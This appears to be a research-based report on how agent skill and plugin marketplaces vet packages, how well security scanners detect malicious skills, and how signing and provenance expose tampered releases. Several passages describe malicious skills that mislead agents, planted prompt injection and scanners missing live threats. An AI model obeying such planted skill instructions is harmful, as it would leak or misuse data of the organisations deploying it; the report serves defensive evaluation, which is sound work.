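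In the files it reads, the scan looks only for signs that a package was built to misuse its access. Anthropic states that a pass does not guarantee safety in every respect, and that the scan will not catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. If someone at the architecture firm uploaded the Tallybrook plugin, a pass would cover the instructions and the totals script, but not submit_report, which receives the firm's data. A pass also would not rule out the agent searching the mailbox for receipts, since a badly worded instruction could cause that without being malicious.

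### OpenAI's directory and its test cases

OpenAI's directory serves both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and its identity check is stricter than the others. Every publisher must verify a personal or business identity, and the directory displays the verified name, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* (as of November 15, 2026). OpenAI rejects plugins from unverified publishers. Li and colleagues wrote in April that no skill marketplace tied publication to a verified identity, which OpenAI's directory now does.

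If the plugin has an MCP server, the publisher must also place a code on the server's domain. The listing then ties a verified name to a domain, which is better evidence than either alone. Someone using a domain that resembles Tallybrook's would also have to pass verification, and the directory would show their verified name.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, as of October 23, prohibit plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. This keeps out many imitations, but it also excludes good plugins that enthusiasts write for other companies' products. The guidelines also prohibit general-purpose tools that hide many operations behind one name, because reviewers need to see each operation separately.

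OpenAI automatically scans the skills in a plugin, and the publisher cannot submit the plugin until the required scans finish successfully. In its July requirements, OpenAI said that every skill must pass safety and security scans, which could take up to two hours. OpenAI does not describe in these documents how the scans work or how often they are right.

Plugins with an MCP server also go through a functional test. The publisher supplies five positive test cases and three negative ones. Each positive case includes a request, the tools the agent should call and the result it should get. In a negative case, the plugin should not act. For Tallybrook, a positive case could be "File my expenses for Tuesday's site visit", with submit_report as the expected tool and a draft matching the sample receipts as the expected result. A negative case could be a request to pay the expenses from the firm's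 bank account. The publisher also provides a test account with sample data and a video of the cases.

OpenAI's reviewers reject plugins whose cases give the wrong results. As of November 23, *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists other common reasons for rejection, including tools that return personal data not mentioned in the privacy policy and tools whose labels do not match their behavior. So the reviewers seem to check more than whether the eight cases run.

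Even so, the publisher writes the test cases and runs the server that answers them. Eight successful cases are useful evidence that Tallybrook's plugin works if Tallybrook is honest, but much weaker evidence if it isn't, because reviewers see what the server returns but not what it does with the receipts afterwards.

OpenAI requires no test cases or video for a plugin that contains only skills. This seems backwards, because a skill's behavior is harder to predict from its files than the behavior of a tool with a fixed schema.

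### When a listed package changes

A marketplace that checks a package only once would miss a case like the cloned Paperclip skills, which the attacker altered after they had appeared on skills.sh. ClawHub audits every release before making it available. Anthropic's directory scans new commits to a plugin's repository and keeps offering the last published version until a new one goes live. If a new version fails the security scan, every later version also has to wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. OpenAI requires a new upload, with its own checks and review, when a plugin's skills or description change.

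Changes to a remote server are harder to control. OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares its tools' definitions (their descriptions, schemas and labels) with the versions OpenAI approved. A new tool becomes available once it passes automated checks, without a new submission or routine human review. If an existing tool's definition changes, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. For example, if Tallybrook adds a tool for mileage claims and rewrites the description of submit_report, the mileage tool can go live while OpenAI holds back the new description.

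But OpenAI keeps only the tool's definition, not the program behind it. Changes to the server take effect before a scan can detect them, and the publisher does not have to submit anything if the definitions stay the same. Tallybrook could start storing every receipt permanently without changing the description of submit_report. The daily scan would miss this, and so would more frequent scans, because they compare only definitions.

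Anthropic commits to initial and ongoing reviews of everything in its directories. For connectors, it does not say how often the ongoing reviews happen, or whether a reviewer repeats the functional test when a Verified connector changes its tools.

### Marketplaces that publish other companies' audits

A marketplace can show the conclusions of outside security companies instead of giving its own verdict, as the registry skills.sh does. In its March audit *endor-scan-full* (2026), the security company Snyk gave a code-scanning skill the result "Warn", with medium risk, because the skill can download and run a program from npm while it works. Tessl, another skill registry, shows the same Snyk finding for this skill but labels the result "Advisory" and tells users that they can install the skill after reviewing the findings. A deployer who compared only the labels might think that Snyk had reached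 two different conclusions.

A skill can also pass despite a serious finding. In April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *scanning-for-data-privacy-issues* (2026) gave a skill "Pass" and rated it safe, while noting that it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The rating is defensible, since nearly any skill that reads files has this weakness to some degree. But this skill also lets the agent run commands and edit files, and a deployer who stopped at "Pass" would not learn that it combines these abilities with the vulnerability.

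Tessl has a separate field for tests of what a skill achieves. For the code-scanning skill, this field shows that nobody has run any, next to a score of 88% for following best practices. This is useful because it keeps readers from assuming that a well-written skill has been tested.

Other plugin publishers use more conventional checks. Dify, an AI application platform, runs 12 automated checks on each submission to its marketplace, and a plugin goes live as soon as a reviewer approves it. Dify attributes most rejections to mechanical faults. Microsoft's *Security Scanning for Plugin Contributors* sets out the rules for plugins that outsiders contribute to its Agent Governance Toolkit, a code repository rather than a store. The scan looks for exposed passwords, vulnerable dependencies, dangerous code and unsafe file operations. Critical and high-severity findings block a contribution, while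 lesser ones only produce warnings. These checks are good at catching an honest developer's mistakes, but a skill can mislead an agent in plain English without containing any of these four faults.

### The checks side by side

The four largest sets of rules differ most in whether anyone tries out the package and whether a deployer can see the results. "Not stated" marks points that the marketplaces' documents don't cover.

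| Marketplace | Identity | Automated scan | Human review | Functional test | Re-check on update | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry (preview, May 2026) | Control of a domain or GitHub account | None of server code | Removal after listing only | None | New entry for each version, no security scan | None |
| ClawHub (November 2026) | Account's right to use the publisher name; legal identity not stated | Every release, before listing | After reports or holds; routine review not stated | None; ClawScan only reads the files (May 2026) | Full audit of each release | Status, risk level and findings |
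| Anthropic, plugins (December 2026) | Write access to the GitHub repository | Every version | Of versions the scan holds; by default a reviewer also publishes each version | Not stated | Scan of each new version; may then go live automatically | Scan results to the publisher; public results not stated |
| Anthropic, Community connectors (November 2026) | Publisher must own or legitimately use the service; method of checking not stated | Yes | Not by default | Not promised for each tool | "Ongoing" review; frequency not stated | Label only |
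| Anthropic, Verified connectors (November 2026) | Same as Community | Yes | Yes | Every tool | Repeat of the functional test not stated | Label only |
| OpenAI, skills only (November 2026) | Verified person or business | Every skill | Review before publication; extent not stated | No test cases required | New upload, checks and review | Not stated |
| OpenAI, with MCP server (November 2026) | Verified person or business, plus control of the server's domain | Skills and tool definitions | Yes, using a test account | Five positive and three negative cases | Daily scan of tool definitions; updates that pass go live automatically | Not stated |

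## How far to rely on scanner verdicts and popularity figures

A marketplace's "Pass" or "Warn" is only as reliable as the scanner that produced it. Most of the evidence on how well scanners work comes from ClawHub, which publishes its scan results. Researchers have used these results to study whether ClawHub's scanners agree with one another and with people who read the same skills.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

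*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, uses a May 31, 2026 snapshot of ClawHub containing the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. It compares the three scanners that then supplied evidence to the marketplace's AI judge: VirusTotal, a static analysis and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. A scanner "flagged" a skill if it rated the skill suspicious or malicious.

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, which is more than half of the marketplace. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Koc and colleagues also compared the scanners in pairs. The static analysis and SkillSpector overlapped the most, with both flagging 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged.

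That last figure overstates how much these two scanners disagreed. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analysis only 4,434, so the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them, compared with the 49% expected by chance, since it flagged about half of all skills. The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static analysis is harder to attribute to different totals, because they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common.

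Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners look for different risks: VirusTotal for malware, the static analysis for dangerous code, and SkillSpector mainly for excessive capabilities. For example, one skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawHub's judge rated it clean. Koc and colleagues think both results were right, because the score describes how much access the user is granting and the clean verdict reflects that the skill is open about it.

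This reading is sensible and probably explains much of the disagreement, but one of the main pieces of evidence for it is weak. ClawHub's judge rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of them and SkillSpector only 6.8%, which Koc and colleagues take as a sign that the two scanners detect different things. But they also report that 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others. So the low figure seems to come from missing results, not from SkillSpector clearing skills that the judge rated malicious.

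Koc and colleagues also have an interest in the result. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their conclusion, that a marketplace needs several kinds of scanner and a further step to weigh the results, describes the system their employers had built. Low agreement could also mean that some of the scanners are often wrong, and a study without human labels can't show which explanation is right. The researchers do state that the judge's verdicts are not ground truth, and they released the data for others to check.

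Researchers without this connection found similarly low agreement on another marketplace. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five. Across skills.sh and ClawHub, individual scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills, so a skill's chance of getting a warning depends heavily on which scanner the marketplace uses.

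### What human reviewers found

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. On June 22, 2026, they recorded all 65,175 listings on the marketplace and the results of three scanners: one based on a large language model (the "LLM scanner"), one based on static analysis, and VirusTotal. All three had usable results for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of those.

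To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose exact files reviewers could inspect. They kept only the 276 listings whose current version matched, file by file, an archive saved on March 20. From these they drew 180 skills, of which 80 had been flagged by at least one scanner and 100 by none. Two people with seven and five years of experience labeled the skills separately, without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, they flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

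A flag from these reviewers means that a skill merits human review, which is much broader than saying it is malicious. They flagged a skill if they found a definite concern about something like privacy, data integrity or money. They didn't flag a skill just for having powerful abilities if its purpose, disclosures and safeguards looked adequate. They would probably have flagged Tallybrook's expense skill if it sent receipts to an outside service without mentioning it, even if Tallybrook had just forgotten to update the description.

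Three rates compare a scanner's verdicts with these labels. Sensitivity is the share of skills meriting review that the scanner flagged. Specificity is the share of the other skills that it did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged skills that merited review. Xiong and Zhang weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills in the pool it represented, so the rates below describe all 276. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

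| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The LLM scanner found more of the skills that merited review than any other scanner, but it still missed about two in five. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed almost four in five. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24.16% merited review after weighting.

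Investigating every flag from any of the three scanners appears to turn up a few more real concerns than using the LLM scanner alone, but many more false alarms. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills merited review and that about 37 of those had no flag from any scanner. The three scanners together therefore caught about 65%, hardly more than the LLM scanner caught alone. Among the skills that did not merit review, about 31% had at least one flag, compared with 19% for the LLM scanner alone. ClawHub's judge weighs the scanners' results instead of counting flags and may do better, but Xiong and Zhang did not test it as a way of combining them.

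The pool held fewer than one in 200 of ClawHub's listings, and every skill in it had gone unchanged for three months because the files had to match the March archive. The rates could be quite different for new skills or ones updated weekly. The labels also depend on two reviewers' judgment, and other reviewers might have judged differently.

The 24.16% also doesn't mean that a quarter of unflagged skills are dangerous. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for something narrower, evidence of malicious intent. Reviewers read every file in 140 random listings that the paper's own scanner had cleared, drawn from ClawHub and another marketplace called skillsmp. They found no threat that the scanner had missed, which puts the share of malicious skills among the cleared ones below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. This is reassuring, but if two in every 1,000 cleared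 skills were malicious, a sample of 140 would still contain none about three times out of four.

Some malicious skills do get past the scanners: Unit 42 found five on ClawHub that were still unblocked between February and May 2026.

### Why most flags can be wrong

To estimate how likely a flag is to be right, a deployer needs to know the scanner's sensitivity and specificity and also the base rate, which is the share of all packages that merit review.

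Suppose that the architecture firm runs the LLM scanner on 1,000 packages, and that 50 of them merit review. The 50 is an assumption, and the scanner's rates in Xiong and Zhang's pool may not carry over to other packages. With those rates, the numbers come out as follows:

- Found: 50 × 0.6106 ≈ 31
- Missed: 50 − 31 = 19
- Wrongly flagged: 950 × (1 − 0.8128) ≈ 178

About 15% of the firm's 209 flags are correct, compared with 67% of the same scanner's flags in Xiong and Zhang's pool. The scanner is no worse in the example, but about 39% of the skills in the pool merited review, which left far fewer skills that didn't for it to flag by mistake. The table shows the size of this effect.

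| Packages that merit review, out of 1,000 | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 186 | 2% |
| 50 | 31 | 19 | 178 | 15% |
| 388 (the rate in the pool) | 237 | 151 | 115 | 67% |

The scan is still useful when 50 packages merit review. A flag raises the chance that a given package is one of them from 5% to about 15%, and a clean result lowers it to about 2.5%. If the firm has time to read only a fifth of the packages, it should start with the flagged ones. But it would be wrong to reject all 209 flagged packages or to treat the other 791 as checked. The static analysis would leave the firm only about 55 flagged packages to read, but they would include just 11 of the 50 that merit review.

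For outright malice the base rate is lower still, and real figures look even worse than the example. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, researchers searched 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by running the suspects and examining what they did. They also tried Cisco's Skill Scanner, an open-source tool, on the collection. It flagged so many skills that at most 1.1% of its flags could have been right, even if it had caught all 157. (The researchers confirmed only what they could observe, so some of the other flags may have been right too.)

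*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, ran SkillSpector with its language model turned off on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Workloft then read all the high and critical findings, except for thousands that a single rule had produced on bundled libraries. None identified anything malicious. Seven accurately described something risky, and the rest (97.5%) were false alarms. Blocking every package with a high or critical finding would have stopped 41 of the 107.

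Many false alarms have ordinary causes. At Workloft, SkillSpector flagged documentation, test files, and skills that quoted an attack in order to tell the agent to ignore it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research, reports that some scanner rules regularly flag a skill for stealing data when it is reading its own access key and contacting its own service. The expense skill could trigger the same warning if it used a script to log in to the firm's expense system. The firm could find out in a minute whether the warning was false by checking which key the script reads and where the script sends it.

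Checking the rest of a project can resolve many such cases. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare skills with their source GitHub repositories in 2,887 cases where two scanners had both flagged the skill. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers also checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign. This is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but the 0.52% does not measure how many skills were malicious, because the model read only parts of each repository and an attacker can also write the repository around a malicious skill. The cloned Paperclip skills, for example, sat in a copy of the genuine project, so they might well have passed this check.

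### The same scanner in different tests

In 2026, Cisco's Skill Scanner found 91% of the malicious skills in one test and 15% in another. Neither figure need be a mistake.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source scanners on 60 benign skills and 80 malicious ones taken from two published collections. It counted a skill as flagged if Cisco's scanner raised even one alert. On that basis, the scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 benign ones. With its optional language model turned on, it did worse on both counts, catching 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 benign ones. The test used a small, self-hosted model, and a larger one might have done better, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding AI improves a scanner.

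*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) compared scanners on 65 malicious and 13 benign skills from live marketplaces. Cisco's scanner found 10 of the malicious skills with no false alarms, and SkillSpector found 13 with one false alarm. The researchers' own detector found 62, but it had a large advantage because they had drawn the sample from skills that their own methods had flagged. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much better their detector is, but it does suggest that the two established scanners can miss many malicious skills that are live on marketplaces.

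A scanner's measured sensitivity depends on the scanner, the collection of skills it is tested on, and how many alerts it takes to flag a skill. A vendor that advertises a detection rate of 91% should also say how many benign packages the scanner flagged and where the malicious ones came from. Without those two facts, the rate is close to useless, since a scanner that flags every package detects 100% of the malicious ones.

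Counting alerts doesn't help much either. Truong-Le and colleagues found that Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a scanner designed for ordinary software packages, gave benign skills an average of 11.7 alerts and malicious ones 6.3. A package may get many alerts just because it is long. The firm would learn more by reading one finding about Tallybrook's totals script than by comparing Tallybrook's alert count with another skill's.

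### How many packages are malicious

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from about one in 1,000 to about one in eight. Koi's 12%, from its audit of ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, is near the top. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reported a similar-looking figure, but for skills with at least one critical security issue (13.4% of 3,984). *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, rated 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (1.9%) "likely malicious".

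| Source | Skills examined | Number counted | Share | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% | Malicious skills that a researcher confirmed |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly on ClawHub | 534 | 13.4% | Skills with a critical finding from an automated scan |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same | 76 | 1.9% | Malicious skills that people confirmed |
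| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious" skills |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% | Malicious verdicts from ClawHub's AI judge |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | 157 | 0.16% | Skills confirmed by running them |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% | Flagged skills that two reviewers judged malicious |

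Koi's and Snyk's figures are similar only by coincidence. Koi counted skills that a researcher had confirmed as malicious, while Snyk's 13.4% is based on automated findings, some of which could be careless mistakes by honest publishers. Snyk's comparable figure is its count of confirmed cases, which is less than a quarter of Koi's, although both companies examined ClawHub within a few days of each other. Snyk worked from a saved copy of the marketplace and counted each combination of author and skill name once, which may explain some of the gap. Neither company published enough to explain the rest.

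Malicious skills tend to arrive in batches. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign. The other six are about 0.2% of the skills it audited, which is close to what the larger studies found. Liu and colleagues likewise traced 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same basic method, and attributed this to a few large campaigns. These figures fit a low background rate with occasional bursts, so an audit's result depends a lot on whether it catches a burst and whether the marketplace has cleaned up since. The risk is higher for anyone who installs a skill during a burst.

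The standard of proof also matters, and the strictest studies probably undercount malicious skills. Liu and colleagues ran each of 4,287 suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds at a time. They later reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed skills and classified 93.2% of them as containing malicious behavior that the short runs had not triggered. If that is right, the true share of malicious skills in their collection could be closer to 4% than to 0.16%. Such a large gap within one study is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

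People who read the same skill don't always agree on whether it is malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as tools for security testing or attack, and 27 as false alarms. The two reviewers could not settle the remaining 121, a third of the total. The researchers left these out when they calculated their detector's precision, which makes malicious and benign skills look easier to tell apart than they are.

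Snyk and Koi also sell security products, and Snyk's report recommends its own scanner. That doesn't make their counts wrong, and Koi's cases led to removals, but readers should notice when a company emphasizes the share of skills with any critical finding over the much smaller share it confirmed.

These percentages don't measure the architecture firm's own risk, because the firm does not install skills at random. Its risk is probably well below the average if it follows a link from Tallybrook's website to a listing, but could be far above it if the firm picks whichever expense skill appears first in a search during a campaign. The estimates are more useful for judging scanners. Even if 1.9% of skills are malicious, the share that people at Snyk confirmed, a scanner that wrongly flags one benign skill in five will produce at least ten false alarms for every malicious skill it finds.

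### Stars, comments and downloads

When scanners disagree, a deployer can learn little from other users' feedback on ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had no stars and no comments, and that only 1.72% had at least one comment. By June, ClawHub had stopped showing the text of comments and showed only the count.

Many skills that could do damage have no public sign that anyone has examined them. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of skills for mentions of powerful abilities, such as running commands or reaching the network, and found at least one in 85.06% of the skills they could read. More than 42,000 of those skills had neither a star nor a comment. The search only matched words and patterns, so it doesn't establish what the skills actually do.

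Downloads are more plentiful but no easier to interpret. The median listing had 515 downloads, and the top tenth of listings accounted for 46.93% of all downloads. Since most skills with hundreds of downloads have no comments, a download is poor evidence that someone has read the files. Some downloads may not come from users, because researchers and other marketplaces copy skills in bulk. Holzbauer and colleagues, for example, retrieved 16,755 skills from ClawHub.

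Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, could predict that a skill would still be on ClawHub at a later date. None did so consistently. In the March data, skills with more downloads were less likely to remain listed, with an association of −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the June data they were more likely to remain, at +0.20, but the association turned negative again when the researchers adjusted for each skill's age. This doesn't directly test whether popular skills are more trustworthy, since publishers also withdraw good skills. But it should discourage anyone from including downloads or stars in a trust score, because a formula that fit ClawHub in March would have predicted the opposite of the June pattern.

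The best evidence for relying on popularity is in Snyk's report. None of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh had a critical finding, whereas 10.9% of all ClawHub skills set off the detector for suspicious downloads. However, this compares the top of one marketplace with the whole of another, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Holzbauer and colleagues made a fairer comparison within skills.sh. At least one scanner had flagged 16.16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.29% of all skills. Among skills from repositories with more than 1,000 stars, the figure was 21.44%. Scanner flags are an imperfect measure of safety, but these figures don't suggest that popular skills are much safer.

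An attacker can also make a skill popular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that attackers can inflate download counts, and that some malicious skills had many downloads before ClawHub removed them. The cloned Paperclip skills were already trending on the day the attacker altered them. Even an accurate count mostly reflects downloads of earlier versions, so 20,000 downloads of Tallybrook's skill would be almost no evidence of whether an update released this morning is safe.

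Popularity can help indirectly, because a widely used project is more likely to have users who report faults in public. The firm can then read those reports and rely on them rather than on the popularity figures. Five detailed complaints about wrong totals, each with a reply from Tallybrook and a fix, are better evidence than any number of stars, and even a skill with only a few hundred users can have them.

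## Checking where a package was built and whether it was altered

An intruder who gets into a registry or a publisher's account can replace a good package after people and scanners have checked it. Signatures can reveal the replacement, and provenance adds a verifiable record of the package's source and how it was built.

### Signing and checking a package with Sigstore

Sigstore, the signing system that uses short-lived certificates, creates a new key for each signature and discards it afterwards. If Tallybrook releases version 2.1 of its plugin as a single archive file, signing takes four steps:

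1. An employee logs in through an account provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token confirming the employee's email address. If an automated build does the signing, the token instead identifies the repository and the workflow, the script that runs the build.
2. The signing program generates a pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the identity to the key. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
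3. The program computes the archive's hash, signs it with the private key and deletes that key. Sigstore's servers never receive it.
4. The program sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Rekor adds a signed timestamp.

When the architecture firm downloads the archive, its verification program recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. It also confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate. The certificate expired long ago, but this doesn't matter because the timestamp shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, as Sigstore's *Security model* explains.

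The program can do all this without knowing anything about Tallybrook, but the firm has to tell it which identity to expect in the certificate. If the program accepts any identity, an attacker can sign a false archive with a free email account and pass the check. The firm should get the right identity, like the package's name, from Tallybrook's own website or contract.

The log also helps the publisher. Tallybrook can discover that somebody has taken over an account, but only if it watches Rekor for signatures made in its name. Even then, the thief may release something before Tallybrook notices.

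### Provenance and the SLSA levels

An employee's signature on an archive does not show how the archive was built. The archive might contain a file that was added on the employee's laptop and is not in Tallybrook's source code. To rule this out, a build service can compile the package from the source and sign a record of what it did.

The usual format for such records comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which gives a file's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains a claim about that file. A label for the type of claim tells other programs how to read it. The claim could be a code review or a test result, but for provenance it describes a build. Simplified, Tallybrook's might look like this:

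```
subject     tallybrook-expenses-2.1.tgz, SHA-256 hash 9f3c...
builder     GitHub's hosted build service
source      github.com/tallybrook/expenses, main branch, commit 4be1...
workflow    release.yml
```

A commit is a saved state of the source code, and its identifier is a hash, so the record points to exact source files.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades this evidence. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains it. Version 1.2 has two tracks, one for builds and one for source code. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels for the first:

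| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance showing how the build worked | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At L1, Tallybrook could write the record itself, and so could an impostor. At L2, the build platform signs the record, so an intruder who swaps the archive on the registry cannot produce a matching one. At L3, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

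L3 changes whom the deployer has to trust. At L2, a developer who can influence the build can still compromise it, whereas at L3 the deployer relies on the platform (SLSA, 2026). On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by using a shared build workflow instead of writing its own, so the deployer must also trust whoever controls that workflow.

The build levels are not ratings of the code itself. A platform can build malware at L3, with provenance that accurately describes the build. The Source Track covers the stage before the build, with records of how each change got into the source, including which accounts took part and whether the project's review rules were in force. Its highest level requires two people to agree to every change.

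### What agent packages carry today

An MCP server on npm can have the same provenance as any other npm package. The easiest way to get it is through trusted publishing. The maintainer authorizes a particular workflow to publish the package, the build service proves its identity with a short-lived token, and npm attaches provenance automatically. In OpenSSF guidance, Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, says trusted publishing is meant to reduce the need for long-lived passwords that a thief could steal.

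When npm made the feature generally available, GitHub (2025), which owns npm, noted that provenance was not available for packages built from private repositories. If Tallybrook keeps its source code private, as many companies do, the lack of provenance is not a sign of trouble, but it leaves the firm with less to check.

Some curators of MCP servers look for this evidence. Stacklok, a software company, runs a registry called ToolHive. Its *Registry criteria* lists provenance verification and an assessment of the SLSA level, alongside criteria such as test coverage and repository stars. It sets no minimum SLSA level, and mentions a scoring system with required attributes only as a future consideration. A firm considering a server listed on ToolHive therefore has reason to look for provenance, but still has to check that it exists.

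Skills are further behind, since the Agent Skills format does not define a signature and Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves verifying a package's origin to others. A publisher can still sign an archive, as Apache Magpie does with its source release, but a host that copies a skill straight from a repository has no reason to look for that signature.

Build provenance would also add less for many skills than it does for compiled software. A plain-text skill needs no build because the agent reads the same files that are in the repository, and the commit identifier already fixes their contents. The firm would want to know who changed the instructions and whether anyone reviewed the change, which the Source Track covers.

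OpenSSF's model-signing project, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes every file in an AI model's folder, puts the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the statement with Sigstore or a conventional key. The deployer can then detect a change to any file, even in a model of several hundred gigabytes. The method doesn't require the files to be model weights, so a publisher could sign a skill's folder of instructions the same way. It doesn't help with a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

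Remotely hosted agents have a narrower kind of signature, which covers only a description of the agent. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, each agent has a card, a short file giving its name, address, abilities and login requirements. Since version 0.3, a card can carry optional digital signatures. A program that receives a signed card arranges its contents in a standard order and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

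A valid signature on a card shows that the holder of the key approved this description of the agent. It does not cover the agent's code or model. If Tallybrook promised in an expense agent's signed card to delete receipts after thirty days, the firm would have good evidence of the promise, which could be useful in a dispute, but no evidence that Tallybrook deletes the receipts.

### Two attacks by trusted maintainers

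Event-stream was a popular npm package whose author had lost interest in it. In 2018 the author handed it to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a new dependency, and a later version of that dependency contained code for stealing from users of a Bitcoin wallet. The code went unnoticed for several weeks.

A signature would not have exposed the theft, because the volunteer was authorized to publish and could have signed each release. It would have shown that a new person was signing, which is useful to know but also happens whenever a project changes hands honestly. Provenance would have helped somewhat more, because the harmful code was in the dependency's published files but not in its public source, so a hosted build from that source could not have produced them. To get valid provenance, the attacker would have had to put the code in the public source, and someone would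 still have had to read it there to discover the attack.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, took much longer to prepare. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed for about two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating logins that took half a second too long.

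Jia Tan signed the releases with a genuine key, so the signatures were valid. Part of the attack was in the release archives but not in the public repository, and provenance would have made that part hard to hide, as with event-stream. However, other parts were already disguised in the repository, and an attacker with a maintainer's rights and two years to work could probably have disguised the rest there too. Mandatory review by a second person would have been a bigger obstacle, if that person read carefully and was not an accomplice.

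Independent rebuilding would have worked against both attacks at about the same stage as provenance checks. A rebuilder compiles the public source on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces identical files, any difference needs an explanation.

### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing maintainers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 affected packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

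Provenance is fairly good at exposing this kind of theft. A stolen npm password lets a thief publish a package, but it doesn't let the thief produce a record from the project's usual build service. A release without provenance is therefore suspicious if earlier releases had it. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes this sign in the March 2026 attack on axios, another widely used npm package. The sign is useless for packages that never had provenance, and someone has to check for it. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones.

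GitHub responded to Shai-Hulud by announcing shorter-lived credentials and wider use of trusted publishing. By 2026, attackers had moved on to the build process. On May 11 they ran their own code inside the release build of TanStack, a set of web development tools, and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The files had valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespaces of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

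SLSA's maintainers say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, although several reports described the TanStack packages as having L3 provenance. They add that a platform meeting L3 would have blocked this route into the build. They have an interest in saying that L3 works, but their argument is sound, because L3 explicitly forbids the interference between builds that the attackers relied on. They also point out that both builds that published malware ended with a status of "failure", which standard tools for verifying provenance do not check. An alert for packages published by failed builds would have caught the malicious packages within minutes.

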